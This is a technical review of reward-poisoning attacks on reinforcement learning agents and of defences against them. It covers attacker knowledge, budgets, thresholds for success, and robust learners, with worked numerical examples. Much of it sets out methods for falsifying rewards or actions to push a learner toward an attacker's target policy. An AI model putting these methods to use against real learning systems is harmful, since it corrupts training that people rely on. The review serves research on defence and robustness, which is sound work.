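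Knowing the weights also helps the attacker hide, because it can keep each false next state about as far from the model's prediction as true next states usually are. On the robotic pushing task, a detector that accumulated prediction errors scored 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but 0.86 when the attacker gave hiding little priority.

Hu and colleagues also tried an attacker that knew neither the exact weights nor the victim's task. It prepared the data with a substitute model that encoded observations differently from the victim. They say the evidence that this works is preliminary.

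### Attacking a victim that learns how to learn

In meta-reinforcement learning, the victim trains on many related tasks to find initial parameters θ that it can adapt to a new task with little experience. Li, Lei and Zhu (2022), in *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning*, attack a version that adapts with one gradient step. If Jᵢ(θ) is the return in task i, the victim maximises the average over tasks of

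Jᵢ(θ + α∇Jᵢ(θ))

Each round of training uses an inner sample of experience, which provides the gradient for the adaptation step, and an outer sample, which measures how well the adapted policy performs. The attacker multiplies the rewards in one or both samples by a number δ. Multiplying the outer rewards by −1 makes the victim seek the worst result. Multiplying the inner rewards changes the adaptation step to αδ∇Jᵢ(θ), so the victim prepares for the wrong kind of adaptation.

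Suppose the two-action victim with a single parameter faces two tasks, and action A is correct in one and B in the other. From θ = 0, an exact gradient step of size 8 takes θ to 2 or −2, and the victim then chooses correctly 88% of the time. With δ = −1, the step goes the wrong way and the victim chooses correctly only 12% of the time. It can raise this to 50% by moving its initial θ to an extreme value, where the gradient is nearly zero and adaptation has almost no effect. If the attacker then stops, the victim still can't adapt from that initial value and stays at about 50%.

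Li, Lei and Zhu call their attack black-box, although the attacker reads both the victim's experience and its current policy. The attacker doesn't know the environment and doesn't need to practice in it, because it adjusts δ by gradient descent on experience the victim collects anyway.

The attacker wants to lower the victim's return after adaptation with true rewards, but it cannot observe that return during training, so it lowers the return in the corrupted training instead. For a given θ, the true return can exceed this substitute by at most a constant times |δ − 1|, so the substitute becomes less reliable as the attacker manipulates the rewards more strongly.

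The intermittent attack changes δ only after θ has settled, while the persistent attack changes δ a little in every round. When the attacker altered only the inner rewards, the average return in a navigation task fell from −10.9 to −30.1 under the intermittent attack and to −298.8 under the persistent one. In a simulated running task, it fell from −63.4 to −129.3 under the intermittent attack and to −101.1 under the persistent one.

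The amount of manipulation varied widely in the example runs, with δ at −12.96 for navigation and 0.967 for running. It is unclear why shortening the adaptation step by only 3% in the running task would do so much harm. The victim resisted the persistent attack when it used a smaller step size than the attacker, although an attacker could respond by reducing its own step size.

### Choosing the moment to attack

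The vulnerability-aware attack of Sun and colleagues targets policy-gradient learners, which update their policy from batches of experience. The white-box attacker knows the victim's algorithm and parameters but cannot practise in the environment. It intercepts each batch before the update and may change the states, actions or rewards. It can change any one batch only by a limited amount (its power) and can alter only C of the K batches (its budget).

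The best change to the current batch depends on later batches, which do not exist yet and which the attacker cannot simulate. The attacker therefore tries only to make the next policy as bad as possible. It runs the victim's update on an altered batch and estimates how well the resulting policy π′ would do, using experience from the current policy π:

average of [π′(a | s) / π(a | s)] × (G − V̂(s))

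G is the return that followed the action. The ratio gives more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often. V̂ is the attacker's own value network, which it trains on the true rewards before altering them. The victim's value estimates would be unreliable because the victim learns from false data.

To identify good moments for an attack, Sun and colleagues define the stability radius of an update. This is the smallest change to the batch that would move the next policy by more than a chosen amount d, measured in the state where the policy moves most. A small radius means that the policy is easy to move. If the attacker's power is below the radius, the victim's loss of return is at most

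4d²γA/(1 − γ)² + 2dA/(1 − γ)

where A is the largest absolute advantage of any action. With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, the bound is about 6A, so even a shift of one percentage point in the policy's probabilities could be costly.

At each update, the attacker works out the best attack within its power and measures how far this would move the policy, without calculating the radius itself. It then compares the movement with those from earlier updates. If it has 150 attacks left for 600 remaining updates, it attacks only when the movement is in the top quarter. This rule assumes that large movements are harmful.

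In the black-box version, the attacker cannot see the victim's parameters. It trains an imitation of the victim with the same algorithm on the same batches, including the altered ones, so it must still know which algorithm the victim uses, such as PPO. The imitation may start from different weights than the victim, and the published procedure does not fit it to the victim's observed actions.

Suppose the imitation of the two-action victim has θ = 0 while the victim has θ = 2. The attacker will overestimate the effect of a small change in θ on the victim's choices by a factor of about 2.4. It may also attack at the wrong time, because an update that easily changes the imitation's choices may barely change the victim's.

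The experiments covered four learning algorithms and five simulated tasks, with results averaged over ten runs. The white-box attack did more damage than random changes, which sometimes helped the victim. Choosing when to attack also worked better than attacking at random times in almost every case. The black-box version remained effective but did less damage. The attack could also teach the victim a target policy, such as always moving right in Cartpole.

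### Making the victims explore

In U2, an attack by Rakhsha and colleagues, the attacker starts without knowing the rewards, the transitions or the victims' algorithms, but knows the possible states and actions, the discount factor and how each episode starts. The attack needs a sequence of L victims that learn the same task one after another, such as personal assistants that each start from scratch with a new user. The attacker sees every state, action and true reward, but can change only the rewards.

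The attacker uses the first few victims to learn about the environment. If it left their rewards unchanged, they would soon stop trying bad actions, and the attacker would learn little about those actions. It replaces every reward with 0 or 1, chosen at random with equal probability. All policies are then equally good, but the victims can't know this without trying everything.

The proof uses two other environments. One particular action gives slightly more reward than the rest in the first environment and slightly less in the second. A victim that rarely tries this action cannot tell the environments apart, so it will probably choose wrongly in at least one of them. A victim that reliably finds good policies in every environment must therefore try the action often.

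Efficient learners give the attacker more data. The guaranteed number of visits grows with 1/α², where α is the most that the victim's return can fall short of the best return under its guarantee. Suppose that every policy taking the action in question spends at least a tenth of its discounted time in the relevant state, and that the victim fails to meet its guarantee with probability 1 in 10,000. The theorem then guarantees, with 90% confidence, about 518 visits for α = 0.001, but only 5 for α = 0.01.

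After each victim, the attacker estimates the rewards and transitions. Its error margins shrink with the square root of the number of visits, so halving them takes four times as much data. Once they are small enough, it sets fines that would work in every environment within the margins:

Δ̂(s, a) = max(0, Q_high(s, a) − V_low(s) + ε/μ_low(s))

The subscripts mark the highest or lowest value consistent with the data. Uncertainty therefore means the attack requires more manipulation, but the target policy still outperforms other policies by the required margin unless the true environment lies outside the error bounds.

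The attacker stops exploring when it can guarantee that no fine exceeds the white-box fine by more than a chosen amount m. The cost of a step is the size of the change to the reward, plus a penalty λ if the victim is off target. With high probability, the average cost per step is at most

(k₀/L) × (bound on the cost of an exploratory step) + (largest Δ* + λ + m) × f

Here k₀ is the maximum number of victims used for exploration, and f is the largest share of steps that the victims' learning guarantee allows off target. Since k₀ grows only with the logarithm of L, the first term approaches zero as the sequence gets longer. The second term differs from the white-box bound only by mf. For example, if f is 1% and m is 0.5, the attacker's initial ignorance adds at most 0.005 per step once exploration is over.

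An attacker may need many victims to get close to the white-box bound. Halving m can quadruple k₀. Rarely visited states can raise k₀ even more, because it can grow with the inverse sixth power of the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state. If that share halves, the attacker may need 64 times as many victims. On the five-square chain, an agent that starts next to the goal and always moves right never visits the first three squares, so the smallest share is zero and the guarantee does not apply.

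U2 also cannot attack a lone victim, since it uses at least one full training run to explore. An attacker that had already watched many ordinary learners could skip this phase, but it might have poor data on the actions those learners avoided. The maze attack of Li, Zhang and Wu avoided this problem because its environment supplied samples of every action. U2 works only with finite sets of states and actions, unlike the two-stage black-box attack for linear environments in the next section.

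### Attacking without a model

The attacker in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) does not estimate the environment or the victim. It sees one step at a time and stores no history. Before the victim starts training, the attacker generates a random policy and uses it to decide which actions to penalize. The attack relies on the victim learning as well from the false rewards as it would from the true ones.

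In the action evasion attack, the attacker penalizes the victim for taking the action that the random policy would take. The victim learns to avoid one arbitrary action in every state, and in some states that action will be the best one. On the five-square chain, there is only a 1 in 16 chance that moving right goes unpenalized in all four squares. Otherwise, a victim that starts in square 1 cannot reach the goal without being penalized.

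Avoiding one action does little harm when a task has many good solutions. The action inducing attack therefore penalizes every action except the one the random policy would take, so the victim learns to behave like the random policy. With only two actions, the two attacks are equivalent. When actions are continuous, both attacks use a distance threshold to decide whether the victim's action matches the random policy's.

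The attacker can intervene rarely because the victim learns to avoid the penalties. Xu and colleagues tested this with six learning algorithms and eight simulated tasks, limiting the attacker to between 0.5% and 20% of training steps in the main comparison. They recorded the performance of the best policy each victim learned, averaged over ten runs.

Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, trained for 600,000 steps with the algorithm TD3, and its best policy scored about 3,500 without an attack. When 1% of the rewards were altered, the score fell to 159 under the action evasion attack and 963 under the action inducing attack. Making the same changes at random times left it at 3,482. When only 0.5% of the rewards were altered, the score was 2,845 under action evasion and 3,072 under action inducing.

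The attacks' effectiveness varied between learners. Action evasion left a soft actor-critic agent with a score of 2,220 at a 1% budget and 55 at a 2% budget. Action inducing was less effective against the same agent at the larger budget, leaving scores of 2,224 at 1% and 2,901 at 2%. Neither attack worked well against one of the deep Q-networks in a lunar landing task.

The attacker altered few rewards, but it changed each one by a large amount. In Hopper, each penalty was 25, while even a very good policy earns only about 4 per step. Being selective about which steps to alter still mattered. Reversing the sign of every reward would make the worst policy look best, but an attacker limited to 1% of steps could not reverse them all. Sign reversal lowered TD3's score in Hopper only to 3,157.

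In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2023) used penalties to make the victim learn a target policy. The penalty is a constant Δ times the distance between the victim's action and the target action, on a scale from 0 to 1. When actions are discrete, every non-target action receives a penalty of Δ.

The attacker does not calculate the smallest penalty Δ that would work. If Δ is too small, the victim behaves almost as it would without the attack. If Δ is larger than necessary, each remaining deviation adds more to the total perturbation than it needs to. Suppose the victim can learn the false task well enough to keep its average distance from the target within d, except with probability p. The expected average distance is then at most d + p, and the expected total perturbation over T steps is at most (d + p)TΔ.

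The victims in the main experiments were a deep Q-network that drove a car up a hill and a TD3 agent that controlled a running robot. After the attacker used up a fixed budget, the victims often stayed near the target policy for a long time. They had largely stopped trying other actions, so they were slow to discover the true rewards.

Further tests covered four more tasks. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm, the attack with Δ = 5 reduced a deep Q-network's average distance from a random target policy from 0.68 to 0.02, and from an expert target policy from 0.33 to 0.09. The attack was less successful against a soft actor-critic agent that controlled a two-legged walking robot. With an expert target policy and Δ = 30, the distance fell from 0.54 to 0.30. The changes to the reward were also large, averaging 9 per step, while a very good walker earns only about 5 per step.

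### What black-box attackers knew beforehand

| Attack | Access while preparing | Access while attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and Munir | Game and reward function | Algorithm, states, actions and rewards |
| Hu and colleagues | Victim's initial weights and training loss; clean environment | Stored data, once |
| Li, Lei and Zhu | None | Current policy and experience |
| Sun and colleagues, white-box | None | Algorithm, parameters and complete batches |
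| Sun and colleagues, black-box | None | Algorithm and complete batches |
| Rakhsha and colleagues | None; the first victims supply the data | States, actions and rewards |
| Xu and colleagues | Rough scale of the rewards | Current state, action and reward |
| Xu and Singh | Scale of the rewards; environment for training some target policies | Current state, action and reward |

The last two attackers do not know how the environment works, but the researchers used knowledge of it to set up the attacks. Xu and colleagues chose penalties larger than the range of average rewards per step, and estimated part of this range from the scores of trained policies. A real attacker might instead observe some rewards first or choose a very large penalty.

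An attacker needs more preparation to make the victim behave competently, such as making a robot walk well in the wrong direction, because the attacker must know how to produce that behaviour. Xu and Singh obtained their medium and expert target policies by training agents in the environment beforehand, while a random target policy requires no such access.

Access to good policies can also strengthen an attack that only aims to do damage. Xu and colleagues repeated the action evasion attack but penalized the actions of trained policies, which are more likely to be useful than random actions. In a simulated swimming task with PPO, the victim's average return during training was 30.1 without an attack and 14.8 when the attack penalized a random policy's actions. It fell to 7.1 with a medium policy and to −2.2 with an expert one.

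The black-box attack of Sun and colleagues, which had no such preparation, left an average return of 25.5 in the same test. It took about 52 times as long to run as action evasion with a random policy. The comparison covered only one task and one algorithm. It also apparently let both attackers alter every batch, so it did not test the vulnerability-aware attack's ability to choose when to attack.

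## When does changing the rewards fail or cost too much?

An attacker that knows everything about its victim can still fail if it can change each reward only slightly. Zhang and colleagues proved that if the limit Δ on the change at each step is small enough, a Q-learner eventually withstands every attack, even when the attacker can read the whole Q-table. Later results concern the total change to the rewards, because some attacks work only if the attacker keeps changing rewards throughout the victim's training.

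### How far bounded changes can move a Q-table

The victim can be compared with two imaginary learners that start with its table and copy each of its moves. At every step, the "plus" learner receives the true reward plus Δ, and the "minus" learner receives the true reward minus Δ. The victim's entries always stay between theirs. Each update mixes the old entry with r + δ + γ max Q. If none of these terms is larger for the victim than for the plus learner before the update, the victim's new entry cannot be larger either. The reverse argument holds for the minus learner.

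The attacker may change its behaviour at every step, so the victim's own table need not converge. The plus and minus learners have fixed reward rules, so the usual convergence guarantee covers them. An extra Δ at every step is worth at most Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which is Δ/(1 − γ). In the long run, up to an error that shrinks to zero, the victim's table therefore satisfies

Q*(s, a) − Δ/(1 − γ) ≤ Q(s, a) ≤ Q*(s, a) + Δ/(1 − γ)

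where Q* contains the true optimal values. With γ = 0.9, an attacker with Δ = 0.01 can shift an entry by at most 0.1.

To reverse the order of two actions, the attacker can at best lower one entry by Δ/(1 − γ) and raise the other by the same amount. It fails if the gap between their true values is larger than 2Δ/(1 − γ). This gives two thresholds:

Δ₁ = ½(1 − γ) × the smallest gap in any state between the best action and the next best

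Δ₂ = ½(1 − γ) × the largest gap in any state between the best action and the best action that the attacker accepts

Below Δ₁, the victim eventually learns the true optimal policy. Below Δ₂, the attacker cannot keep the victim on the target policy, although it may stop the victim from settling on the optimal one.

On the five-square chain, the smallest gap is 0.1385, in square 1. Square 1 is also the only square where the target policy differs from the optimal one, so both thresholds equal 0.05 × 0.1385, or 0.0069. If the attacker also wanted the victim to move left in square 4, where the gap is 0.361, Δ₂ would rise to 0.018.

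The theorem assumes the usual conditions for Q-learning convergence, including a shrinking learning rate. The experiments broke that condition by using a constant rate of 0.9. This does no harm on the chain, because a shrinking rate averages out randomness, and the chain's moves and true rewards are not random. In a noisy environment, the estimates of a victim with a learning rate of 0.9 would keep shifting with its latest reward, and the values in its table could leave the range. The theorem also doesn't limit how long convergence takes, so the attacker may control the victim for a long time before the guarantee applies.

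Zhang and colleagues derived a third threshold from their non-adaptive attack, which raises the values of target actions by Δ/(1 + γ) and lowers the others by the same amount. To produce a chosen table, the attacker must set each reward to the entry minus γ times the best value in the next state. The change in reward is therefore at most Δ/(1 + γ) for the entry and γΔ/(1 + γ) for the next state, which add up to exactly Δ. The attack narrows each gap by 2Δ/(1 + γ), so it succeeds whenever Δ exceeds

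Δ₃ = ½(1 + γ) × the largest gap in any state between the best action and the best action that the attacker accepts

On the chain, Δ₃ is 0.95 × 0.1385, or 0.132. The Fast Adaptive Attack's guarantee requires a larger bound, which Zhang and colleagues found by simulation to be 1.

Whenever the target policy differs from the optimal one, Δ₃ is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times Δ₂. The ratio is 19 for γ = 0.9 and 199 for γ = 0.99, so the theorems leave a wide range of bounds undecided.

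### Where the true limit lies

A victim with a single state shows how loose both thresholds can be. Action A gives a reward of 1, action B gives 0, and both return to the same state. With γ = 0.9, A has a value of 10 and B has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The gap between them is 1, so Δ₁ is 0.05 and Δ₃ is 0.95.

If the attacker always subtracts Δ from A's reward and adds Δ to B's, the victim sees rewards of 1 − Δ and Δ. It learns to prefer B once Δ exceeds 0.5, a threshold far below Δ₃.

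No attack can keep the victim on B when Δ is below 0.5. If an attack did keep it there, B's entry would be the victim's best value, and its long-run average could not exceed 10Δ. A's entry would average at least 1 − Δ plus 0.9 times the average of B's. B can stay ahead only if 1 − Δ is at most a tenth of B's average. That tenth is at most Δ, so Δ must be at least 0.5. The guarantee of failure therefore covers values of Δ only up to a tenth of the true limit.

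On the chain, the best attack that uses fixed changes adds Δ to the reward for every move into the wall and subtracts Δ from the reward for every move to the right. Walking into the wall forever is then worth −1 + 10Δ, and leaving for the goal is worth 0.385 − 3.44Δ, so the attack succeeds when Δ is above about 0.103.

| Per-step bound | One state | Five-square chain |
|---|---|---|
| Every attack fails below (Δ₁) | 0.05 | 0.0069 |
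| The best fixed attack succeeds above | 0.5 | 0.103 |
| Zhang and colleagues guarantee success above (Δ₃) | 0.95 | 0.132 |

The non-adaptive attacks that worked on the chain at Δ = 0.1 were slightly below the limit for fixed changes. The victim seldom reaches square 1, so it may not have finished learning in the experiment's 100,000 steps.

### When rewards must stay within a range

Many reward signals have a fixed range. For example, a user may be unable to rate a film below one star. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies attackers that must keep every false reward between 0 and 1, the same range as the true rewards. The victim plays T episodes of H steps each. The attacker can change the rewards and can also secretly replace the victim's action before the environment carries it out.

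Rangi and colleagues don't allow the attacker to interfere when the victim takes the target action, because altering rewards to keep the victim on that action would make the total perturbation grow in proportion to T.

Under this rule, changing rewards alone cannot work in some tasks. One such task has two states and episodes of two steps. In either state, the victim can stay or switch to the other state. Staying gives a reward of 0.25 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2, and switching gives a reward of 1 from either state. The attacker wants the victim to always stay.

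A victim that starts in state 1 and stays twice earns 0.5. If it switches and then stays in state 2, it earns the reported reward for switching plus 0.6. The attacker can cut the reward for switching to 0 but no lower, and it is not allowed to change the 0.6. Switching first therefore earns at least 0.6, which is more than the target policy's 0.5.

Replacing actions alone fails in the same example. If the attacker turns the switch into a stay, the victim earns 0.5 either way and has no reason to prefer the target action. If the attacker lets the switch happen, the victim earns 1.6.

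Changing both actions and rewards always works. Whenever the victim deviates from the target action, the attacker carries out that action instead and reports a reward of 0. The victim then reaches the same next state as it would have by taking the target action, but without the reward. In the example, trying to switch and then staying earns 0.25 instead of 0.5. The attacker doesn't need to know the rewards or transitions.

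This attack requires little manipulation because the attacker acts only when the victim deviates from the target actions. If those actions yield an average reward of at least 0.25, each deviation adds at least 0.25 to the victim's regret, so a victim with a total regret of 1,000 can deviate at most 4,000 times. For learners whose regret grows like √T, the total perturbation and the number of replaced actions therefore also grow like √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

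An attack that must work on every such learner needs a total manipulation, C, that grows at least as fast as √T. Rangi and colleagues cite a learner by Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021) whose regret in true rewards is of order √T + C². If C grows more slowly than √T, this regret grows more slowly than T, so the learner cannot keep following an inferior target policy.

When rewards have no fixed range, changing them is enough for the attack to succeed. In the example, the attacker can report −0.2 for switching, which makes the detour worth 0.4. For the general case, Rangi and colleagues built a black-box attack that estimates the average rewards but not the transitions. It sets the penalty for deviating large enough to work even if a deviation leads to the best possible future and the target action to the worst. With ten steps per episode and average rewards between 0 and 1, the false reward for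 deviating at the first step could be more than 9 below the reward for the target action. The individual changes are large, but total perturbation grows only like √T, up to logarithmic factors.

The impossibility result for bounded rewards concerns how much the attacker must change the rewards in total. The attacker could still win the two-state example by raising the reward for staying in state 1 from 0.25 to just above 0.3. This would change the rewards by about 0.1 in every episode that starts there, or 100,000 over a million such episodes, while √T is 1,000.

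### A test for linear environments

A false reward for one action will mislead a victim that keeps a separate estimate for each action, regardless of what it has learned about the others. A victim that shares parameters across actions can be harder to mislead. In a linear Markov decision process, each state-action pair has a list of d features, φ(s, a), and the reward is their weighted sum, φ(s, a)·θ. The transition probabilities are also linear in the features.

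Suppose there is one state and every episode lasts one step. The target action has features (0.5, 0) and reward 0.4, and the other action has features (1, 0) and reward 0.8. A linear learner always predicts twice as much reward for the other action, so penalties help the attacker only if they make the estimated weight negative. If the attacker reports a reward of −1 every time the victim takes the other action, a least-squares fit gives a negative weight only when the victim takes that action in more than a sixth of all steps. The attacker must maintain this proportion, so the total perturbation grows linearly with T.

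Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, call such cases intrinsically robust and give a test for them. The attacker looks for false reward weights θ̂, which may differ between the steps of an episode, that

maximise ε

subject to Q̂(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q̂(s, a) + ε for every non-target action a

φ(s, π†(s))·θ̂ = φ(s, π†(s))·θ

‖θ̂‖ ≤ √d

The first two constraints apply at every step and in every state that the target policy visits at that step. Q̂ denotes values under the false rewards. The equality keeps the target policy's own rewards unchanged, and the last constraint limits the size of the weights. The program is convex, so standard software can solve it when there are finitely many states and actions.

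The solution, ε*, is the largest margin by which the target action's reward can exceed every alternative's without changing itself. In the example, the equality fixes the first weight at 0.8. The other action's reward is still 0.8, so ε* is −0.4. If the other action's features were (0.8, 0.6), the attacker could set the second weight to about −1.07. This would cut that action's reward to 0 and leave the target's at 0.4, so ε* would be at least 0.4.

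Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call an environment attackable if, for any no-regret learner, some attack can make the learner follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes while the total perturbation grows more slowly than T. They prove that an environment is attackable exactly when ε* is positive.

If ε* is positive, the attacker uses the false weights whenever the victim deviates. The victim then faces a fixed environment in which each deviation adds at least ε* to its regret. The number of deviations is therefore at most the regret divided by ε*, and each change is bounded in size, so the total perturbation grows more slowly than T.

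To prove the other direction, it is enough to find one no-regret learner that resists. The proof uses LSVI-UCB, which fits linear action values by least squares, adds a bonus for uncertainty and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose an attack kept this learner on the target policy with total changes that grew more slowly than T. The learner would collect a number of observations proportional to T along that policy, so the average change per observation would shrink toward zero. Its estimates for the target actions would therefore approach the true values. Since it still chooses those actions, its estimates for the alternatives must be no higher. Together, these estimates would give a solution of the program with a margin of at least zero, which contradicts a negative ε*. A margin of exactly zero also counts as robust, because success requires the target action to be strictly better.

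### How far the test reaches

The impossibility half of the result guarantees only that attacks fail against some no-regret learner. In the example with parallel features, a learner that ignores the features and keeps a separate average reward for each action would be easy to fool. The attacker would report a reward of 0 whenever the victim tried the better action, and the victim would soon settle on the target action. "Intrinsic" robustness therefore depends on both the environment and how the victim represents its choices.

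The proof also uses a modified version of LSVI-UCB. The standard version applies a constant amount of regularisation, which pulls the weights towards zero, while the modified version increases it with the square root of the number of episodes. The modified learner's average regret still goes to zero, but its regret bound grows like T^(3/4) instead of √T.

An attack counts as successful here only if the target action is the best one at every step and in every state that the target policy visits. An attacker that needs only most of the target actions might succeed even when ε* is negative. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the program to a set of acceptable actions in each state, provided that all the resulting policies visit the same states.

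They also present the two-state example of Rangi and colleagues as a case with ε* = −0.1. This holds if episodes can start in either state and the false rewards must stay between 0 and 1. However, the printed limit on the weights allows negative rewards, which let the attacker make the margin positive. If every episode starts in state 1, the target policy never visits state 2, so the attacker can cut the reward for staying there and get a margin of 0.25 even with rewards between 0 and 1.

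A further claim connects the program to Δ₃. If the attacker may change each reward by at most Δ, the margin is supposed to be

ε* = 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ)

In the one-state case with rewards of 1 and 0, this formula gives a threshold of 0.95, which is wrong whether or not the attacker can change the target's reward. Under the program, the attacker cannot change it and can only lower the other reward to 1 − Δ. The margin is then Δ − 1, which is positive only when Δ is above 1. If the attacker could change both rewards, the margin would be 2Δ − 1, which is positive only when Δ is above 0.5.

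The error is in the proof, which replaces 2Δ/(1 − γ) with 2Δ/(1 + γ) without justification. The formula gives the margin that Zhang and colleagues' non-adaptive attack achieves, but a larger margin is possible. The main theorem does not rely on this step.

### Attacking a linear environment without knowing it

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also designed a two-stage attack for an attacker that knows the features but not the rewards or transitions. The first stage lasts about √T episodes.

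In stage 1, the attacker looks for a direction in feature space along which the target actions score higher than the alternatives. It builds false rewards from this direction, including rewards for the target actions. An action also affects which state comes next, so the attacker estimates this effect by regression and subtracts it. Once the attacker can tell from its error margins that the target policy is best under the false rewards, it stops adjusting them. The victim then mostly follows the target policy, and the attacker records the true rewards before replacing them.

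In stage 2, the attacker uses this record to estimate how much better each alternative really is. It then penalizes only the alternatives, each by more than its estimated advantage. It also makes limited extra changes to the target actions' rewards to compensate for the false rewards in stage 1.

If stage 1 lasts T₁ of the T episodes, the bound on total perturbation contains the terms √(T × T₁) and T/√T₁. Lengthening stage 1 increases the first term because it disturbs the victim more, but reduces the second because the estimates become more accurate. With T₁ = √T, both terms equal T^(3/4). For 100 million episodes, T^(3/4) is 1 million and √T is 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

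This theorem requires the victim to be an optimistic learner that builds a model of its environment, the attacker to know a set of states that the victim cannot leave, and stage 1 to produce varied enough data. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also assume, without proof, that the distortions of stage 1 have a limited effect on the victim later. The bound contains the number of states as a factor, so it means little for continuous tasks. If either stage fails, the algorithm returns "non-attackable", but another attack might still succeed.

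### Tests on learned environments

Standard control tasks are not linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained networks to find features that make the tasks approximately linear. Because this training is random, the same task produced some representations with a positive ε* and others with a negative one. For each of four tasks, they collected 100 learned environments of each kind and attacked a victim in each for up to 20,000 episodes. In Half-Cheetah, for example, the attack aimed to make the simulated robot run backwards.

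| Task | Predicted vulnerable: goal reached | Predicted robust: goal not reached | Predicted robust: perturbation did not level off |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 98% | 93% | 100% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% | 94% |
| Mountain Car | 98% | 88% | 92% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% | 95% |

Total perturbation levelled off in every environment predicted to be vulnerable, but the test for levelling off was lenient. The researchers fitted a straight line to the early part of the attack and checked whether later perturbation mostly stayed below it. An attack that continued forever at a lower constant rate would also have passed.

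The goal measure is more direct, but an attack can miss its goal for reasons other than robustness. Both groups include the same task, so the difference must come from the learned features. Poor features could prevent a victim from learning any complicated behaviour, including the attacker's. The published measures track perturbation and the target behaviour, but not whether victims in the robust group could still learn the original task.

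Another experiment added noise to artificial linear environments with 20 states. When ε* was more than 0.1 from zero, even the strongest noise in the reward weights changed the prediction in at most 2% of cases. When ε* was closer to zero, the same noise changed it in 40% of cases. Even low levels of noise in the features could often reverse the prediction. This makes the test less reliable for real tasks, where the features are learned approximations. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore offer no guarantee for the original, non-linear task.

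### Making the best action stand out

Zhang and colleagues propose designing the rewards so that the best action is better by a wide margin, a defence that the formula for Δ₁ also suggests. On the chain, raising the penalty for each move from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the gap in square 1 from 0.139 to 0.204 and Δ₁ from 0.0069 to 0.0102, without changing the best policy.

Multiplying all rewards by 10 raises Δ₁ tenfold, but this helps only if the attacker's bound does not grow too. For example, rescaling increases the effect of a hostile user's "dislike" as much as an honest user's. The designer also needs a good idea of the optimal values before training, and a careless change to the rewards can change which policy is best.

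Larger gaps also help some other learners. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves a regret bound of U + √(UC) plus a smaller term, where C measures corruption and U is inversely proportional to the smallest gap. Quadrupling that gap therefore halves √(UC). Bounds of this type usually measure regret using the rewards the learner receives, so the loss in true rewards can be larger.

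### Working backwards from the attack

In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) give the victim a way to reason about what the attacker did. They assume an attacker like that of Rakhsha and colleagues, which makes the smallest change to the rewards, measured here by Euclidean distance, that gives the target policy a chosen margin, ε†. The victim knows the transitions and sees the entire poisoned reward function.

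An attacker that changes the rewards no more than necessary leaves every alternative policy it pushes down exactly ε† behind the target policy. The victim can look for these exact gaps, work out which true rewards could have produced them, and choose the policy with the best worst-case result across those rewards.

In the one-state case with true rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B, an attacker with ε† = 0.1 changes them to 0.45 and 0.55. An undefended victim always picks B and earns nothing. The defended victim sees a gap of exactly 0.1 and infers that the true rewards are 0.45 + α and 0.55 − α, for some unknown α ≥ 0. If it picks A with probability p, its average true reward differs from the average reward it sees by α(2p − 1), so p must be at least 0.5 to rule out a loss. B still looks better, so the victim picks A no more often than it must and chooses p = 0.5. It earns 0.5 on average, half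 of what it could have earned without an attack.

The general method is a linear program, and it guarantees that the defended policy earns at least as much under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones. In a four-state example, the defended policy scored 0.03 under the true rewards, while the optimal policy scored 0.34.

The victim has to guess an upper bound on the attacker's margin, ε†. If the guess is too low, the victim finds no trace of the attack and follows the target policy. If the guess is too high and nobody attacked, the victim may mistake a natural gap between rewards for a trace. With true rewards of 0.45 and 0.55, it would then mix the two actions and earn 0.5 on average instead of 0.55. An attacker that knows the guess can choose a margin above it, although this requires larger changes to the rewards.

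Random noise in the poisoned rewards also hides the exact gaps and weakens the defence. The defence applies only to finite tables and rewards fixed before training, so it does not cover an attacker that adapts its changes as the victim learns. Banihashem and colleagues leave larger problems, which need function approximation, to future work.

### Learners that expect false rewards

A learner can also limit the damage without guessing the attacker's aim. Researchers have studied this mostly for bandits, tasks in which the learner repeatedly chooses among actions and the state never changes. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) summarises the progress. In a 2018 result, regret grew with the total corruption C multiplied by the difficulty of telling the actions apart. By 2019, the two terms were added rather than multiplied. With two actions, a gap of 0.1 and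 C = 100, this change reduces the main terms from 2,000 to 210, ignoring logarithms and constants. For Markov decision processes with changing rewards and corrupted transitions, later work achieved regret of order √T + C.

In general, a learner cannot avoid regret that grows in proportion to the attacker's budget C. For linear bandits with d features, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) presents a learner whose regret bound has a corruption term of order dC, which matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds against an attacker that sees the chosen action and its true reward before deciding on the change, but the learner must be given C in advance.

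Such protection reduces the learner's reward even when nobody attacks. Suppose action B gives a reward of 0.5 and action A appears to give 0. An attacker with a budget of 10,000 could have hidden a true reward of 1 on each of the first 10,000 tries of A. To rule this out, the learner must try A more than 10,000 times. If A's true reward is 0, the learner loses at least 5,000 in reward by not choosing B on those tries. An attacker can still succeed with a budget somewhat larger than the learner is designed for, so these learners are consistent with the √T attack of Rangi and colleagues.

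*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) assumes a fixed rate of corruption instead of a fixed budget. At each step, an attacker has a probability ε, which must be below one half, of replacing the reward with a false one drawn from any distribution. The learner estimates average rewards robustly, tracks the normal range of each estimate and rejects values outside it.

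The assumption that rewards are falsified at random fails for attacks that change rewards only when the victim deviates from the behavior the attacker wants. If the victim tries an action on 1% of steps and the attacker falsifies the reward every time, only 1% of all rewards are false, but the victim never sees a true reward for that action.

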